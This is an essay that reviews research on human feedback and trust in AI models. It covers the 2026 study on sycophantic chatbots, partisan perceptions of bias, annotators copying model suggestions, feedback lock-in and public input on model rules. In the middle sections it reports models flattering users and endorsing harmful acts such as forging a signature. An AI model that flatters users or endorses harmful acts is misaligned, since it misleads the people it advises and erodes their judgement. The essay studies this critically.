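Popular opinion is usually right about everyday facts, but people don't choose their questions at random. Suppose popular opinion is right on 950 of 1,000 questions. A chatbot that always repeats it is right 95% of the time on questions picked at random, which is better than many human advisers and a good reason to rely on it for such questions. But if people are five times as likely to ask each of the 50 questions that popular opinion gets wrong, perhaps because they have heard conflicting claims, those questions make up 250 of every 1,200 asked, and the chatbot's accuracy falls to 79%.

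Experts are also a crowd, but their consensus is more trustworthy than popular opinion when the facts can change their minds. If a drug stopped working, doctors would see patients fail to recover, and their consensus would eventually shift. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that human testimony in training data supports a model's answers only if data selection and training preserve the facts' corrective influence. By this standard, some expert opinion is better evidence than others, since economists can rarely test rent control the way pharmacologists test a dose. An expert's click to choose a reply is also weaker evidence than the expert's belief, since experts too may prefer the better-written reply.

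The rest of training only partly offsets the influence of popular opinion. Models first learn from texts that include reference works and corrections of common myths, and checkable rewards penalise wrong answers in mathematics and programming. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something or what later undermined it. If so, a model could learn to write like a careful encyclopedia but fail to retain which claims careful people have withdrawn. No program can verify most medical or legal advice, so checkable rewards don't cover it, and OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after a training stage that included such rewards.

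Following opinion is right when the question is about opinion. Whether people in a town find a phrase offensive depends on their views, so a model that follows a fair sample of those views meets the first premise. The premise doesn't apply to choices about tone or acceptable risk, because no independent fact settles them.

| Question | What survives of the argument |
|---|---|
| A fact that most people know, or can easily check | Little, since opinion and fact rarely part |
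| A fact about which a false belief is common | Nearly all of it, unless other training corrects the belief |
| What a community thinks | Nothing, if the raters represent that community |
| What a chatbot should do where values conflict | The argument doesn't apply, and trust depends on whether the right people had a fair say |

The second row is the troublesome one, because users don't know which of their questions belong there.

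### Agreement and trust in the 2026 *Science* study

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people trust a model more when it takes their side. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts consisted of 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the poster.

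The models sided with the Reddit posters in 51% of cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. On requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The headline result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 51, 47 and 48. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. A ratio could not be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero by design.

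These rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side. The median model took a clear side in 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice and 1,432 of its 6,560 replies to harmful statements. On those figures, a typical model explicitly endorsed the harmful act in roughly one reply in ten.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how agreeing replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit post whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated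 effect of the agreeing reply compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
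| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after a critical reply and 50% of those written after an agreeing one.

The critical chatbot in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" while staying polite, so it was not a model of honest advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show how much less people would trust a careful adviser than a flatterer, or that people were wrong to feel more justified about their own conflicts.

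But this design makes the result about trust more informative. The researchers fixed both chatbots' verdicts before anyone described a conflict, so neither verdict depended on what the person had done. By the first premise, neither chatbot deserved trust about who was right. Participants still trusted the one that agreed with them more, and often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The study itself used a popular vote on Reddit to decide who was in the wrong. This doesn't necessarily undercut its findings, because the voters had nothing to gain from the verdict, while the person asking for advice did. The findings also held when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgements instead. Bystanders can provide better evidence about a quarrel than the approval of one of the people in it, even though they have heard only one side.

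A company therefore can't use trust ratings to certify that its model is trustworthy. These ratings don't measure influence well either. Participants trusted a reply more when they believed a person had written it, but a reply that agreed with them changed their judgement about as much when they believed an AI had written it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2026 study of ordinary use by Sharma and colleagues, in which users gave higher than baseline ratings to conversations that risked leading them towards false beliefs or actions against their own values.

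### Seeing the model as the other side's

People also lose trust in a model when they think its answers favor their political opponents. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth showed more than 10,000 Americans how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them.

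This method uses popular opinion as ground truth for slant. This is a suitable way to measure how answers come across, but it can't establish which answers are accurate, or whether the slant came from raters, source texts or company policy.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how people respond when told that a model favours the other party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 people who held one of six economic beliefs discussed it with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. Before the chat, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

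Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the mild warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the strong warning removed 28% of the effect. The share of people who fully reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, so they weren't simply ignoring the chatbot. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Participants' trust in AI chatbots generally also fell, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

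This distrust is more reasonable for advice about values than for arguments people can assess for themselves. If conservatives learn that mostly liberal raters trained a model, they have a reason to discount its advice on how to weigh equality against economic freedom, since other raters might have produced different advice. They have less reason to discount an argument about trade deficits. In the experiment, the warnings made a well-supported argument less persuasive even though the argument had not changed.

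Group loyalty can lower trust in AI whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with the user. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked with chatbots presented as members of their own political group or the opposing one. They trusted AI less when a chatbot from their own group disagreed with them than when it agreed, and less when a chatbot from the opposing group agreed with them than when it disagreed. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a chatbot loses trust when it departs from the views people expect of its supposed side. A company that trained for trust could therefore end up with a model that repeats each group's usual opinions.

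### Presenting a company's choices as the public's

Coyne gives a different reason for distrust. A developer remains fully responsible for the results if annotators only extend its own judgements, but if they serve as evidence or hold authority, the developer can say it had good reason not to overrule them, and some of the responsibility shifts away from it. A developer could exploit this by advertising that the public decided while still controlling the choice of raters, the instructions and the final answer. Coyne compares this with what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering".

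A user harmed by such a model has been misled about who is to blame. People who trusted the model because "the public" had shaped it also no longer have that reason to trust it, even if its answers are good.

A company can consult the public without passing off its own choices as the public's if it is open about who decides. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked replies to prompts on contested subjects. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed most over politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI turned some of the differences into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and the company said public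 input was less likely to change its highest-level rules.

That is an honest account of a consultation in which OpenAI made the final decisions. It would be misleading for OpenAI to later cite the survey as evidence that the public chose the rules. The 80% agreement also calls for caution, because OpenAI selected the prompts and replies, and the model that applied the Model Spec had already learned from human preference data. Some of the agreement may reflect that earlier training.

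### When people return a model's opinions as feedback

The same circularity can arise whenever people take their views from a model and then judge it. Crowdworkers may even ask a model to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had noticed answers written by language models. They relied mostly on signs such as writing style and speed, so they may have missed some cases and wrongly suspected others. Earlier studies estimated that about a third of crowdworkers use models for writing tasks. The share may be lower when the task is to choose between two replies, which takes less effort than writing. But even a minority who copy from the same source can make a majority vote much less accurate, as the earlier example with a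 shared website showed.

A model can influence labels even when people don't hand over the whole task. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers tag quotes from community discussions about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, their tags included 40% of those GPT-4 had proposed for the same quotes. When they could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase.

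GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. The model hadn't improved, but a company with only the second set would have concluded that people largely agreed with it. The suggestions also changed how annotators described the community. Annotators working alone identified "basing decisions on data" as the reason for getting vaccinated in 4 quotes, while those who saw the suggestions identified it in 19. The annotators who saw the suggestions reported understanding the task better but worked no faster.

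Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop gets out of control. In their model, an AI and its users all estimate some unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI also learns from every user's overall opinion, giving each opinion λ₁ times the weight its holder claims for it. Each user gives the AI's opinion λ₂ times the weight it claims. Nobody realises that their own earlier opinion is part of what they hear back. With N − 1 users, one trip around the loop multiplies old evidence by

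(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product of the number of users and the two weights is 0.25. An observation's influence therefore shrinks to a quarter with each round trip between the users and the model, and new observations outweigh it. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so the influence of the first few observations quadruples with each round trip and later ones can't outweigh them. Qiu and colleagues proved that when the product is above 1, the group's estimate never converges on the truth, however much evidence arrives. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just over 0.1.

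The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up, and the distance could be small if the early observations were good. The danger is that everyone becomes more and more certain and stops responding to new facts, which violates the argument's first premise. The result also assumes that people never discount the opinions echoed back to them. As Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, and fact-checking and independent sources of AI capability counteract the feedback loop.

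Evidence from real use is suggestive at best. In a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the range of concepts in users' own messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower after the release of some new GPT versions, though it also grew over time in some cases. A new version may attract different users or different tasks, so the drops don't prove that people absorbed the model's opinions.

Developers can limit the problem by collecting some judgements from people who haven't seen the model's answer, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their comparison group.

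### What could give people grounds for trust

Publishing who gave the opinions and how the developer weighted them would let outsiders look for such problems. OpenAI did this in January 2026 with data from its public survey. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 prompts, with participants' ratings from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). A reply's score adds up, for each criterion it meets,

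average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

and then divides the total by the highest achievable score.

Because the formula is public, anyone can work out who has influence. If 16 people give "explain both sides" an average rating of +5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so a criterion that one participant writes is rated only by that person. If they rate it +10, it also contributes 10. One enthusiast can therefore count as much as 16 moderate supporters. That may be a sensible way to protect unusual ideas, but critics can now argue about it. Hitzig and colleagues say their formula isn't necessarily the best and invite others to try alternatives on the raw data.

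In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of comparisons, while the scores matched the crowd's overall ranking about 75% of the time. The scores therefore reflect the group's preferences better than any one member's. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

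Disclosure can also reduce trust, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did. If a company says only that its raters leaned one way, people may discount everything the model tells them. It would help more to state which parts of the model's behaviour depend on the raters' opinions and which on tests or expert sources.

Chatbots that show disagreement in their answers seem to lose little trust. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that supported a user's opinion, opposed it, or presented both sides. The balanced chatbot's average trust score was 5.49, compared with 5.17 for the supportive one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot's lower scores were statistically significant. The study partly fills a gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which had no balanced version, and suggests that companies needn't choose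 between flattering people and contradicting them. But balance is justified only where the disagreement is reasonable. A chatbot that presented both sides of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania might earn similar ratings, but it would mislead people.

For factual questions, the most direct remedy is to test models on questions that the crowd gets wrong. Suppose again that popular opinion is right on 95% of questions. A model that repeats popular opinion scores 95% on a random test. So does a model that avoids every popular error but makes unrelated mistakes on 5% of the questions. On a test made up only of popular errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%. The six economic beliefs could supply a few such questions, if the model isn't told which side to argue and if the economists are right. A developer would also have to keep adding newly found errors so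 that a model can't pass by memorising a published list.

Factual tests can't show how a model should behave where values conflict, but a public panel could choose written principles for it to follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles much more easily than it can thousands of crowdworkers' choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says that published rules give people something concrete to question.

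In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Sana and colleagues later used the resulting list to judge their models. According to *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024), the public's list overlapped moderately with Anthropic's own but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each list, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance.

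The public has an interest in objectivity, so it makes sense for people to decide that a model should follow the evidence even when it is unpopular, and to leave it to experts and tests to establish what the evidence is.

The trial doesn't show that the model followed the principles people chose. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The vote was also a form of majority rule, so the losing side's principles had no effect. In its later survey, OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

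*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the project's own report, notes that people chose each principle separately, without seeing examples of how a model might apply it. Someone who voted for both honesty and kindness never said what the model should do when an honest answer would hurt, so that choice was left to the model. The report concludes that such trade-offs need much more human input.
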